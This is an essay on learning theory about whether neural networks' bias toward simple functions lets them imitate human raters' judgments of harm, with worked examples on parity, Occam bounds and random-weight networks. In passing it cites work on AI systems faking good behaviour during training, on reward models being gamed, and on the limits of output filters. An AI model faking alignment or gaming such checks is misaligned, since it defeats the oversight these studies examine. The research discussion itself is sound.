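# Whether neural networks' simplicity bias matches the structure of human and model judgment

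## The argument and the terms it uses

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learner to choose simpler functions among those that fit its training data. Some researchers credit it with much of the success of neural networks, which have enough parameters to memorise their training data yet often predict new cases well. The bias also matters for the narrower task of imitating judgment. AI developers collect verdicts on their models' outputs from people and other AI systems, then train another network to give such verdicts. How well that network handles new cases depends in part on whether the original judge's way of judging has the kind of simplicity that networks favour.

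An evaluator is a person or model that gives a verdict (a score, a label or a preference) on an item. One example is a rater whom a company pays to mark each of a chatbot's answers "harmful" or "acceptable". The rater's verdict function is the rule that maps what the rater sees to the mark the rater gives. Nobody has written this rule down, and the rater could probably not state it. Its inputs include the answer, the user's question, the company's instructions and perhaps the answer that came just before. If the company trains a network on ten thousand of the rater's past marks to predict the next one, that network is an imitator.

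In the worst case the imitator fails. Theorists have proved that every learner has some function it cannot learn from examples, and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some quickly computable functions defeat every efficient learner. The usual reply is that a rater is nothing like the worst case. Spelled out, the reply has four steps:

1. Evaluators, human or machine, compute functions that are smooth, compositional and short to describe.
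2. Networks that learn by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of parameters to reduce error) favour such functions.
3. The two kinds of simplicity, the evaluator's and the network's, coincide on the inputs that arise.
4. So a realistic number of verdicts is enough to imitate the evaluator, whatever the worst-case theorems say.

The argument is most likely to fail at step 3. Steps 1 and 2 could both be true, but if the functions that are simple for the rater differ from those that are simple for the network, step 4 does not follow. The phrase about inputs that arise makes step 3 easier to defend, because the imitator has to match the rater only on the sort of answer a chatbot gives, and its errors on gibberish don't matter. The phrase also narrows the conclusion, since next year's chatbot may write kinds of answers that this rater never marked.

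### What "simple" can mean

The description length of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program or code that specifies it. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) define in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* as the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs a given object. Nobody can compute it in general, though any successful compression gives an upper limit. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input. A verdict function could require a very long program if written from scratch, but a very short one if the program can use a good model of English and human affairs.

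The choice of "a fixed language" matters because program length depends on it, as Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. The usual defence is that changing the language adds only a constant, but he doubts that the constant is always small enough to ignore. He also distinguishes program length from the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm, and both from a looser usage in which "simpler" means "more probable beforehand". The looser usage would undermine the four-step argument, because if "simple" means "whatever networks tend to learn", step 2 is true by definition and gives no information about raters.

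A function is smooth when it gives similar verdicts to similar inputs, so whether a function of text is smooth depends on how we measure similarity. "Never mix these two cleaning products" and "always mix these two cleaning products" differ by only one word, but they give opposite advice, and any reasonable rater would give them opposite marks. They are therefore close together if we compare their wording and far apart if we compare their advice.

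A function is compositional when it consists of a few parts, each of which depends on only a few inputs. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) define an exact version called compositional sparsity, in which the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs and each part takes at most a small constant number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can compute in polynomial time has this property. The compositional part of step 1 therefore requires almost no further assumption, at least for anyone who thinks that a rater's brain does nothing an ordinary computer could not do in reasonable time. But the property is so broad that it gives the argument little support. Functions that no efficient learner can learn also have it, and Danhofer and colleagues accept that it does not by itself make a function learnable. If the four-step argument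 works, it must therefore rely on some other property as well.

One candidate is low sensitivity. For a function of yes/no features, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-feature changes that alter the output, and the average sensitivity is its mean over all inputs. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) applied this notion from the theory of Boolean functions to language in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*.

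### Two short rules with five features

Suppose the rater looks for five warning signs: the answer names a dangerous substance, gives quantities, lists steps in order, explains how to avoid detection, and omits any caution. Each sign is present or absent, so there are 32 combinations. One possible rule marks an answer harmful if at least three signs are present. Another marks it harmful if an odd number are present.

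| Signs present | Combinations | Single changes that flip the "at least three" verdict | Single changes that flip the "odd number" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average over all 32 | | 1.875 | 5 |

Under the first rule, only the 20 combinations with two or three signs are near the boundary, and each has three changes that cross it, so the average sensitivity is 60/32 = 1.875. Counting sign by sign gives the same figure. Changing one sign changes the verdict only when exactly two of the other four are present, which happens in 6 cases out of 16, and 5 × 6/16 = 1.875. The two counts must agree because average sensitivity equals the expected number of features that would each change the outcome if flipped, an identity that *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) applies to majority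 votes. When the number of features n is large, the chance that a given feature is decisive in a majority vote is about √(2/πn). With 101 warning signs, the average sensitivity would therefore be about 8 for the majority rule and 101, the highest possible, for the odd-number rule.

Yet each rule fits in one line of code that counts the signs and then either compares the total with three or checks whether it is odd. Both are also compositional, since a program can go through the signs one at a time and carry forward a running total or an odd/even flag. Description length and compositionality therefore do not distinguish the two rules, but networks treat them differently. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can express the odd-number rule but have trouble learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains why, and *Understanding the Parameter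 Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers lean towards low sensitivity even before training, when their parameters are random.

A rule can also have low average sensitivity but a long description. Suppose there are thirty warning signs, and so about a billion combinations, and the rater marks an answer harmful exactly when the first sign is present, except at a thousand randomly chosen combinations, where the verdict is reversed. The rule's average sensitivity is still almost exactly 1, but writing it down takes more than 20,000 bits, nearly all of them for the list of exceptions, and no imitator can guess an exception it has not seen. An imitator can ignore the exceptions if they are as rare among real answers as among all combinations, but it will be wrong much of the time if they happen to cover the answers users get most often.

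Hahn and colleagues extended the measure from lists of yes/no features to text, the form that real answers take. Roughly, they count the separate stretches of a text that could each be changed alone to flip the label, and they give more weight to changes that are plausible in context. In a set of film reviews, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93 and "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88. Judgments of sentiment generally scored low, while tasks that call for reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another, had the highest averages. Most of these estimates rely on a language model's labels, so they might reflect the model's own brittleness. To test this, they had people label altered versions of 60 film reviews and 30 implication problems, and the gap between the two tasks remained.

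This is some evidence for step 1, but only for certain verdicts. A rater who responds to the overall tone of an answer is probably computing a low-sensitivity function, but checking whether a dosage is right, or whether the third step undoes the second, is closer to the implication task, where changing one word in any of several places reverses the verdict. Marking answers as harmful plausibly involves both kinds of judgment.

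The same study bears on step 3. Simple models without pretraining (earlier training on large amounts of general text) did worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, showed no such association across tasks, although within the film reviews its accuracy still fell as sensitivity rose. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies internal features from which a low-sensitivity function can compute the label. If they are right, a verdict can be a jagged function of the words but a smooth function of the network's features, and smoothness in the features is what matters for imitation.

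### Where the argument comes from

The four-step argument has no single canonical statement and is assembled from separate parts. The oldest part concerns the world rather than judges. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argued that the functions people care about in practice often need exponentially fewer parameters than generic functions, because physical processes have symmetry, act locally and build large things out of small ones. Goldblum and colleagues made a similar claim in terms of description length. They argued that real datasets compress well, unlike random ones, and that neural networks are also biased toward what compresses.

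A structured world implies structured human judgments only with a further premise. The regularities in a photograph of a cat come from cats and light. Those in a label of "harmful" come partly from what the answer would do if someone followed it, and partly from the rater's upbringing, instructions and mood, and physics gives no guarantee that these are structured. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) suggests one such premise, that the structure comes from the brain. If the brain's wiring resembles that of a deep convolutional network, it has to use local algorithms, and these would have been good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. Human judgment and network learning would then match because the brain and the network are alike. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, mainly about vision.

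The essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) comes closest to combining steps 1 and 4. It claims that human values are "relatively computationally simple" and that a language model learns them along with everything else because people write about them so much. As evidence it cites reward models, the networks that developers train on preference labels to score AI outputs. These often consist of a single layer or a small network on top of a large pretrained one, and they work tolerably well. This is good evidence, but only for short description in the conditional sense, meaning that little more is needed to predict a preference given everything the large network already computes. It does not show how much of the verdict function the large network failed to capture. The essay also concedes that a reward model may fail when another system optimises directly against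 it.

In August 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth had published a more careful version of the argument, *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether ordinary deep learning, with no special effort, might produce an AI system that pursues human values. He split the question in two, and the first part concerns a network that learns only to predict data. Such networks end up with simple internal representations of trees, often a single neuron or a single direction in the space of activations, although a tree is a complicated object. Wentworth explained this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant far away from the object and drops the rest, and that a predictor with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries. He estimated a probability of about 70% that human values would have a similarly simple representation in a broad class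 of systems.

The second part concerns training on human feedback. If a network already has a simple representation of values, it can score well on the feedback by using that representation directly. Wentworth, who wrote the best-known optimistic version of the argument, put the chance of this step working at only 10–20% if the first step holds. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance, and perhaps half that in the long term. His work, as described in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), no longer relies on this happening by default. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to search a network's internal concepts for a suitable target and then aim the system at it.

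### Predicting a verdict and learning the standard

Wentworth's figure for the second part is low mainly because he worries that networks might imitate raters too well. Feedback is always a proxy for what people value, and a learner with enough clean data can do better by modelling the process that produced the feedback, including its mistakes, than by modelling the values. The outcome he hopes for depends on data that is good enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters work. He allowed that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

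Suppose the company's policy defines an answer as harmful if it would materially help someone cause injury. The rater mostly applies this definition but also marks as harmful any answer that mentions a weapon, even a history lesson, and so departs from the policy on 8 of every 100 answers. An imitator that learned the rater's habit would predict every mark, including the 8 that are wrong under the policy. If it learned the policy instead, it would judge all 100 answers correctly but predict only 92 of the rater's marks.

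The four-step argument, as stated, concludes that an imitator can predict a rater's verdicts, which is the first achievement. This would hold even if the verdicts were foolish, provided they were foolish in a simple way. Whether simplicity bias also helps with the standard depends on what kind of errors the rater makes. Scattered, patternless errors take many bits to describe, so a learner that prefers short descriptions may ignore them and end up closer to the policy than its training labels are. But if the errors follow a short rule, such as "mentions a weapon", the learner will pick it up quickly.

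*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes this point against the optimists. The simplest algorithm that fits a lot of data about the world will contain a good description of the world, but the simplest algorithm that fits human feedback need not contain the aims the feedback was meant to convey. The feedback may, for instance, reward agreeableness over sincerity. The essay is pessimistic about alignment, but its argument does not require step 4 to be false, because it assumes that training finds what raters actually reward.

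Even a careful rater can give a verdict that departs from their own standard. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat feedback as the joint product of what evaluators value and what they believe the AI system has done. A rater who wrongly believes that the chatbot checked a dosage against a reference work will approve an answer they would otherwise have marked as harmful. Lang and Forré propose modeling those beliefs explicitly in order to infer the rater's values from the verdict. An imitator that only predicts verdicts does not need to separate values from beliefs, and even high agreement with the rater on new answers cannot show whether it has done so.

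## What theory says about learning simple and complex verdicts

High agreement on new answers is the most we can expect from step 4, and the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out even that. If the rater has marked 20 of the 32 combinations of the five warning signs, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill in the other 12. For any unmarked combination, half of these ways make it "harmful" and half make it "acceptable", so the imitator's prediction is right in exactly half of them. David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that every learner's score on unseen cases is 50% when averaged over all yes/no problems. In another version, which involves no average, for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly, although some other learner gets that task perfectly right.

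The 50% figure depends on weighting all completions equally, and almost all of them are patternless. At most one sequence of labels in 512 has a program ten bits shorter than the sequence. The equally weighted average therefore measures, in effect, how well learners predict coin tosses. It applies to the rater only if each new mark is unrelated to the earlier ones, which is hard to believe if the rater is following a policy.

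Goldblum and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of description length. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, because we can store the classifier plus a short list of corrections instead of the labels. Random labels do not compress, so no classifier that is short relative to the dataset can do much better than guessing on them. For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

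CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

Here CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the true label a low probability, K(p) is the classifier's description length, and c is a small constant. Pure guessing among C classes has a penalty of ln C, which is one bit per label when there are two classes. On 100,000 random labels, a classifier of 1,000 bits could reduce that penalty by only about 0.01 bit per label.

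The same reasoning gives a test for structure. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two standard sets of small photographs. The labels shrank so much that the team could reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that they were random. None of these labels were raters' verdicts on text, but the same test applies to raters' marks. If an imitator saves more bits on the marks than it takes to describe the imitator, the marks have structure. That is enough to set the uniform average aside, but it is far from showing that ten thousand marks are enough to learn the rater's rule.

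### How many marks a short rule needs

Suppose the rater's rule has a description of K bits in a language that we fixed in advance, and the rater never deviates from it. The imitator searches for any rule of at most K bits that agrees with all m marks. Call a rule bad if it disagrees with the rater on more than a fraction ε of the answers that users get. A particular bad rule agrees with one randomly chosen mark with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K rules with descriptions this short, if no description is the beginning of another. The probability that any bad rule survives is therefore less than 2^K × e^(−εm). To keep it below δ, we need

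m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a rule of 1,000 bits, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, the Occam bound gives (693.1 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 14,000 marks.

Real raters are inconsistent, so no short rule will agree with every mark, and the imitator has to choose the one with the fewest disagreements. It now needs enough marks for every short rule's disagreement rate in the sample to be within ε of its true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the truth, puts the probability of a larger gap at no more than 2e^(−2ε²m) for each rule. The same count of rules then gives

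m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 140,000 marks, ten times as many. The guarantee is also weaker, because the imitator's choice may be up to ten percentage points worse than the best short rule. Chance can make the chosen rule look up to five points better than it is and the best rule look up to five points worse.

Without noise, the company's ten thousand marks could support a rule of about 715 bits, or 90 characters of plain text. With noise, they could support only about 64 bits, or eight characters, which is too short for a harm policy. However, learners often succeed with fewer examples than these bounds require. More importantly, K counts only what the rule adds to the language, and the language may include a large pretrained network, provided that the network never saw the marks. K is then the conditional description length from the first section.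 If a few dozen bits are enough to steer a good language model to this rater's way of marking, ten thousand marks are plausibly enough.

The derivation uses simplicity only to count rules. Any list of 2^K rules, however bizarre, would give the same bound if we drew it up before seeing the marks. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified version of Occam's razor on this basis, treating simplicity as a property of whole classes of hypotheses rather than single ones. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a rater's rule to be short. It also does not limit how long the search for a matching rule can take.

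### Short rules that defeat efficient learners

A rater could secretly run each answer through a standard cipher with a 128-bit key and mark it harmful if the first bit of the result is 1. Anyone who has the key can compute this rule in microseconds. Since the cipher is public, only the key adds to the description length, and the noiseless Occam bound requires (88.7 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,900 marks. Those marks almost certainly single out a good rule, but the imitator still has to find it among 2¹²⁸ keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody knows a substantially faster method, and cryptographers design such functions, called pseudorandom functions, so that none exists.

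The difficulty does not depend on how the learner represents rules. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich and co-authors, which assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can learn all circuits up to a certain polynomial size from examples, even if its answer can be any fast program.

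Two of the researchers who had argued that real data have short descriptions later helped build a measure that accounts for computing limits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to every polynomial-time observer without the key, even if the program that generates it is short. They divide the information in data into a part that such an observer cannot predict and a part that it can extract as structure, which they call epiplexity. The cipher rater's marks have a very short description but almost no epiplexity. Step 1 of the argument needs a measure closer to epiplexity than to description length, because the imitator is a network with limited compute.

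### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

No rater uses a cipher, but a much more ordinary rule is also hard to learn. Suppose each answer has a hundred yes/no features, and the rater marks it harmful when an odd number of ten particular features are present. The imitator knows the form of the rule but not which ten features count. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets, so naming one takes 44 bits, and the Occam bound gives a sample size of about 700 marks.

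If the marks are free of noise, Gaussian elimination is a fast way to learn from them. Each mark tells the learner whether a certain sum of unknowns is odd or even, so it is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Gaussian elimination solves these equations by removing one unknown at a time, and *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains that the learner needs only a number of examples proportional to the number of features. Networks trained by gradient descent do not work this way, and the next section's experiments show that they have difficulty learning from these marks.

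Theorists use a model called statistical-query learning to explain the difficulty. In this model, a learner can query only averages over the marked answers, such as the proportion that give quantities and are marked harmful, and each average may be off by a small tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because each adjustment to the network depends on an average over many examples.

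Nearly all such averages are useless for learning a hidden parity. If every combination of the hundred features is equally common, exactly half of the answers with any one feature are harmful, and the same is true for any two features, or any nine of the ten that count. Only a query that involves all ten gets a reply other than one half. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one query can effectively test only about 1/τ² candidate sets, where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 sets out of 17 trillion, so the learner may need more than a billion queries.

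Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a two-layer network trained with a variant of gradient descent learns a parity of k out of d features from about d^(k−1) examples. This matches the known lower limit for this kind of method up to logarithmic factors. The table lists this figure, ignoring constants and logarithms, beside the description length and the noiseless Occam bound.

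| Features that count, out of 100 | Bits to name them | Marks by the Occam bound | Marks for gradient training, by order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 330 | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 26 | 450 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 44 | 700 | 10¹⁸ |

The ignored constants matter a lot in the last row, where the estimate is larger than the number of possible sets. But even an estimate a billion times smaller would be a billion marks. Kou and colleagues also list a method that needs only about d examples, though its network size and number of training steps both grow exponentially with d.

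Shoshani and Shamir identify two weaknesses in the statistical-query explanation. It allows the replies to contain small errors chosen by an adversary, which ordinary gradient descent does not face. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, whereas in practice networks fail even on a fixed one, such as the parity of all the features. They therefore proved the difficulty directly for networks with one hidden layer and standard random starting values. The gradients are so small that training resembles a random walk, and progress takes a number of steps exponential in the size of the hidden set. With ordinary settings, their constants require sets of hundreds of features, so the theorem does not strictly cover our case of ten. The difficulty is specific to ordinary networks and training methods. Shoshani and Shamir note that other researchers have designed contrived networks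 that learn every parity, because the architecture and starting values make training carry out Gaussian elimination.

Parity is hard to learn even though a tree of two-input gates can compute it, so a compositional structure does not guarantee that a function is easy to learn. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model made of such trees. They proved that, under a condition on the size of the parameters, the model has no traps for any function it can represent. A trap is a setting of the parameters where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. For parity they found extremely flat regions instead. A model that has learned half of the parity gets almost no reduction in error for it, so the training signal gives little indication of how to change the parameters.

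Raters contradict themselves, so their marks are noisy, and solving linear equations no longer works well when there is noise. Gaussian elimination adds many equations together, and the errors add up too. If the rater flips 10% of marks at random, a sum of fifty equations is correct only 50.0007% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm, which learns noisy parities in subexponential time. This is faster than trying every set of features but still far too slow for large problems. A large computer could test all 17 trillion sets of ten features out of a hundred against a few thousand noisy marks, but not the roughly 10²⁹ sets of fifty.

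### What extra structure the argument needs

Compositional sparsity does reduce the number of parameters a network needs. For functions built from small parts, Danhofer and colleagues state that a shallow network may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to reach accuracy ε with d inputs, whereas a deep network that follows the function's structure needs about d × ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, that is ten billion parameters compared with a thousand. But this result concerns what a network can represent, and parity shows that training may not find the representation. The argument also requires an assumption about how the parts fit together.

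Low degree is one possible form of simplicity. We can write every function of yes/no features as a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the number of features in the largest parity with a nonzero weight. With a hundred features, a function of degree two has at most 5,051 terms, and a learner can estimate each weight from a simple average. A function of degree ten can have up to about 19 trillion terms.

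Low sensitivity is a rougher guide to how easily a rule is learned. A majority vote over 101 warning signs has an average sensitivity of about 8 and the parity of ten features has one of exactly 10, yet gradient methods learn the majority vote far more easily. This is because about 64% of the majority vote's total squared weight is on single features, so each sign is a small clue by itself. The parity has no weight on anything smaller than the full set of ten, so smaller groups of features give no clue. A sensitivity near zero would make a rule easy to approximate, but at moderate levels the learner also needs clues to start from.

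Staircase functions provide such clues. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) explains that the larger parities in these functions build on smaller ones step by step. Suppose mention of a dangerous substance raises the rater's suspicion a little, quantities raise it further if there is a substance, and ordered steps raise it again if both are present. A network can learn the substance first, then the quantities, then the steps. Danhofer and colleagues report that gradient descent, applied layer by layer to specialised networks, learns staircase functions in polynomial time. A related measure, the leap, is roughly the largest number of new features the learner has to discover at once. It is one for a staircase and ten for our parity. Kou and colleagues cite results in which the number of examples grows as d^(k−1) for a leap of k, or as d when the leap is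 one.

How hard a rule is to learn depends as much on the inputs as on the rule itself. The hardness results for parity assume that all combinations of features are equally common, which is unlikely for warning signs. If each feature instead appears independently in 2% of answers, about 17% of all answers are harmful under the parity rule, but the figure is about 85% among answers with any particular one of the ten hidden features. Simple counting therefore finds all ten. This favours the four-step argument, which considers only inputs that arise. But the rule "harmful if any of the ten is present" now agrees with the parity rule on about 98.5% of answers, so an imitator that learns it instead will seem very accurate until a new chatbot starts to write answers in which two of the features appear together.

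Extra supervision is another solution. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each of the function's small parts. For parity, this means labels for the running odd/even count as well as the final mark. A company could ask the rater to record intermediate judgments, such as whether the answer names a substance and whether the quantities are usable. This helps only if the recorded steps are the ones that produce the mark, and final marks alone cannot show whether they are. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) notes that several different arrangements of parts can compute the same function, so input-output data need not identify the true one.

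The first step of the argument should therefore be narrower than "short and compositional". It should be the claim that the rater's verdict depends mostly on small groups of features that a pretrained network already has, where each group carries some signal by itself or builds on a group that does. Whether this is true depends on which features the network has. If it already had a feature for the parity of those ten signs, the hard rule would become the easiest one possible.

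### When nobody can compute the harm

The situation is different when an adversary chooses the inputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that sit outside a language model and are meant to block harmful prompts or outputs. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models and some sources of harmful prompts, no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. If the model cooperates with malicious users, slower filters fail too.

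The result about outputs is closer to a rater's job. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model or has trained on examples of both kinds. The standard of harm is a mathematical function that neither the model nor the filter can access. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the world's response to the output. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

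A realistic safety evaluator meets some of these conditions. Companies use filters that need less compute than the models they guard, and some answers have effects that no rater could foresee. But the theorems show only that troublesome models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct are contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. That is a fair reason for caution when someone is looking for a weakness, but it gives little support for expecting ordinary answers to ordinary users to be indistinguishable in this way.

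The rater's verdict also differs from the standard in the second theorem because a person reaches it in a few minutes from the text. If no efficient procedure can detect the harm in an answer, the rater will presumably also miss it and mark the answer acceptable. An imitator that also marks it acceptable has predicted the verdict correctly. The theorem limits how well any efficient evaluator, human or machine, can detect real harm, but it does not address whether one evaluator can copy another.

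### Simplicity and the rater's errors

Even a rater who can recognise harm makes systematic errors, and we cannot tell which marks are errors by favouring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases the person has. They start from the point that behaviour alone puts no limit on the reward function, because for any set of wants, however absurd, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe.

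Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the true combination is likely to be more complicated than the absurd ones. Any combination that yields the rater's marks contains all the information needed to compute them, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the marking rule. Several absurd combinations come very close to that minimum. In one, the rater wants nothing and follows the marking rule. In another, the rater wants exactly the marks given, including "harmful" for a history lesson that mentions a weapon, and so never makes an error. The sensible account, in which the rater wants to catch dangerous answers but overreacts to weapons, must also specify where the errors are and how large.

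This last part is a conjecture, which they support with examples. Seeing an irrelevant number shifts the price people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need many such details. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices count as errors.

A firmer part of the result comes from reversing both halves of the sensible account, so that the rater wants dangerous answers to get through and is systematically bad at arranging it. The marks are the same, and the description is only a few bits longer, because only the signs change. Description length depends on the language, and a model trained on human writing may well provide one in which the sensible account is short. But in any language where reversing a sign adds little to the description, the reversed account will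 be nearly as short, so simplicity will favour the sensible account slightly at best.

None of this makes the marks harder to predict. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and the competing accounts all predict the same marks. They differ only in what would count as a correction. An imitator can therefore reproduce the 8 marks in every 100 that depart from the company's policy without representing them as mistakes. To infer the policy from the marks, the company has to supply what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, for example that the rater is trying to follow the written policy and that marks triggered only by the mention of a weapon are errors.

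## Experiments on which functions neural networks favour

A vast number of rules fit any set of marks, and we cannot use bounds that count short rules to predict which one a trained network will learn. A network with random parameters still computes some function, so we can start to find out without any marks by drawing the parameters many times and seeing which functions come up most often.

### Networks with random weights

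Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, did this with a network that takes seven yes/no inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 units and gives a yes/no output. We can think of the inputs as seven warning signs and the output as "harmful" or "acceptable". Seven signs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. Some rules came up many times in ten billion draws, whereas we would expect no repeats if every rule were equally likely. A rule's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which implies that the most common rule appears about once in 89 networks. If this pattern holds all the way down the list, the most and least common rules differ in frequency by about 39 orders of magnitude. This is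 an extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion covers only the first ten orders of magnitude.

To measure complexity, the team wrote each rule's 128 verdicts in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones. They then computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as we read along it. A rule that depends only on the last sign gives 0101..., which soon offers nothing new. All the common rules had low complexity. The length of the shortest logical formula and two measures based on sensitivity gave similar results, although the measures did not always recognise the same regularities. The probabilities stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

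P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a random network computes the rule f, K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for its description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on the rule.

There is a general reason to expect a limit of this form. Anyone who knows the network design can rank all the rules by how often random networks compute them and give the common ones short codes. A rule computed by one random network in a thousand then needs a code of only about ten bits. Common rules therefore have short descriptions, once we allow for the length of the design itself. But a rule with a short description can still be very rare among random networks. The argument also doesn't prove that networks have any bias, since a design that made all rules equally likely would satisfy the limit too.

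Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved a bias in a much simpler network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Take two features, each 0 or 1, with weights of sizes 3 and 1. If both weights are positive, the output is yes for three of the four combinations. With +3 and −1 it is yes for two, with −3 and +1 for one, and with two negative weights for none. Each choice of signs gives a different count, and the same holds for any number of features. If the signs are random, every count from zero to one below the maximum is therefore equally likely. With seven features, each count has a probability of 1 in 128. Only one rule never outputs yes, so it has that whole probability to itself. Many rules output yes about half the time, and those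 with the same count share that probability, so each is much less likely on average.

Here, a simple function is one that gives the same output for most inputs. A bias towards such functions would fit a rater who marks almost everything acceptable, but it doesn't explain how the rater chooses the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding layers of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, strengthens this bias in very wide networks.

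Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same bias in a larger network. They drew random weights for a four-layer image classifier and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, meaning that fewer photographs could change label if altered slightly. They also trained the seven-input network on rules of different complexity. Its error on unseen input combinations rose with the complexity of the rule, and it generalised poorly on random rules.

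### Changing the strength of the bias

Some other property of networks could still be producing the good predictions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) therefore varied the bias itself through the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its summed input. Spreading the random starting weights more widely weakens the bias when this function is tanh, an S-shaped curve, but hardly affects it when the function is ReLU.

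They again used seven inputs, trained each network on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Networks with narrowly spread weights did well on simple rules. Networks with weights spread eight times as widely still fitted the training set perfectly but did much worse on the new combinations. Both kinds did badly on very complex rules.

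Even under the weaker bias, each of the simplest rules was about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. This was not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple rule, because the number of rules doubles with each added bit of description length. If each added bit also halves the probability of a single rule, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a complex rule as a simple one. If each added bit cuts that probability by only a third, the rules at each length are together 4/3 as likely as those one bit shorter, which over sixty bits favours complex rules by a factor of about thirty million. In the networks with narrow weights, the probability came close to halving with each added bit, and in the others it fell by less.

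The team also set a ceiling on complexity, discarded every solution above it, and measured how error on new combinations changed as they raised the ceiling. For the learner without a bias, error grew in proportion to the ceiling, much as the Occam bound predicts. The strongly biased network's error barely changed once the ceiling was above the complexity of the true rule, because the network seldom produced solutions more complex than that rule.

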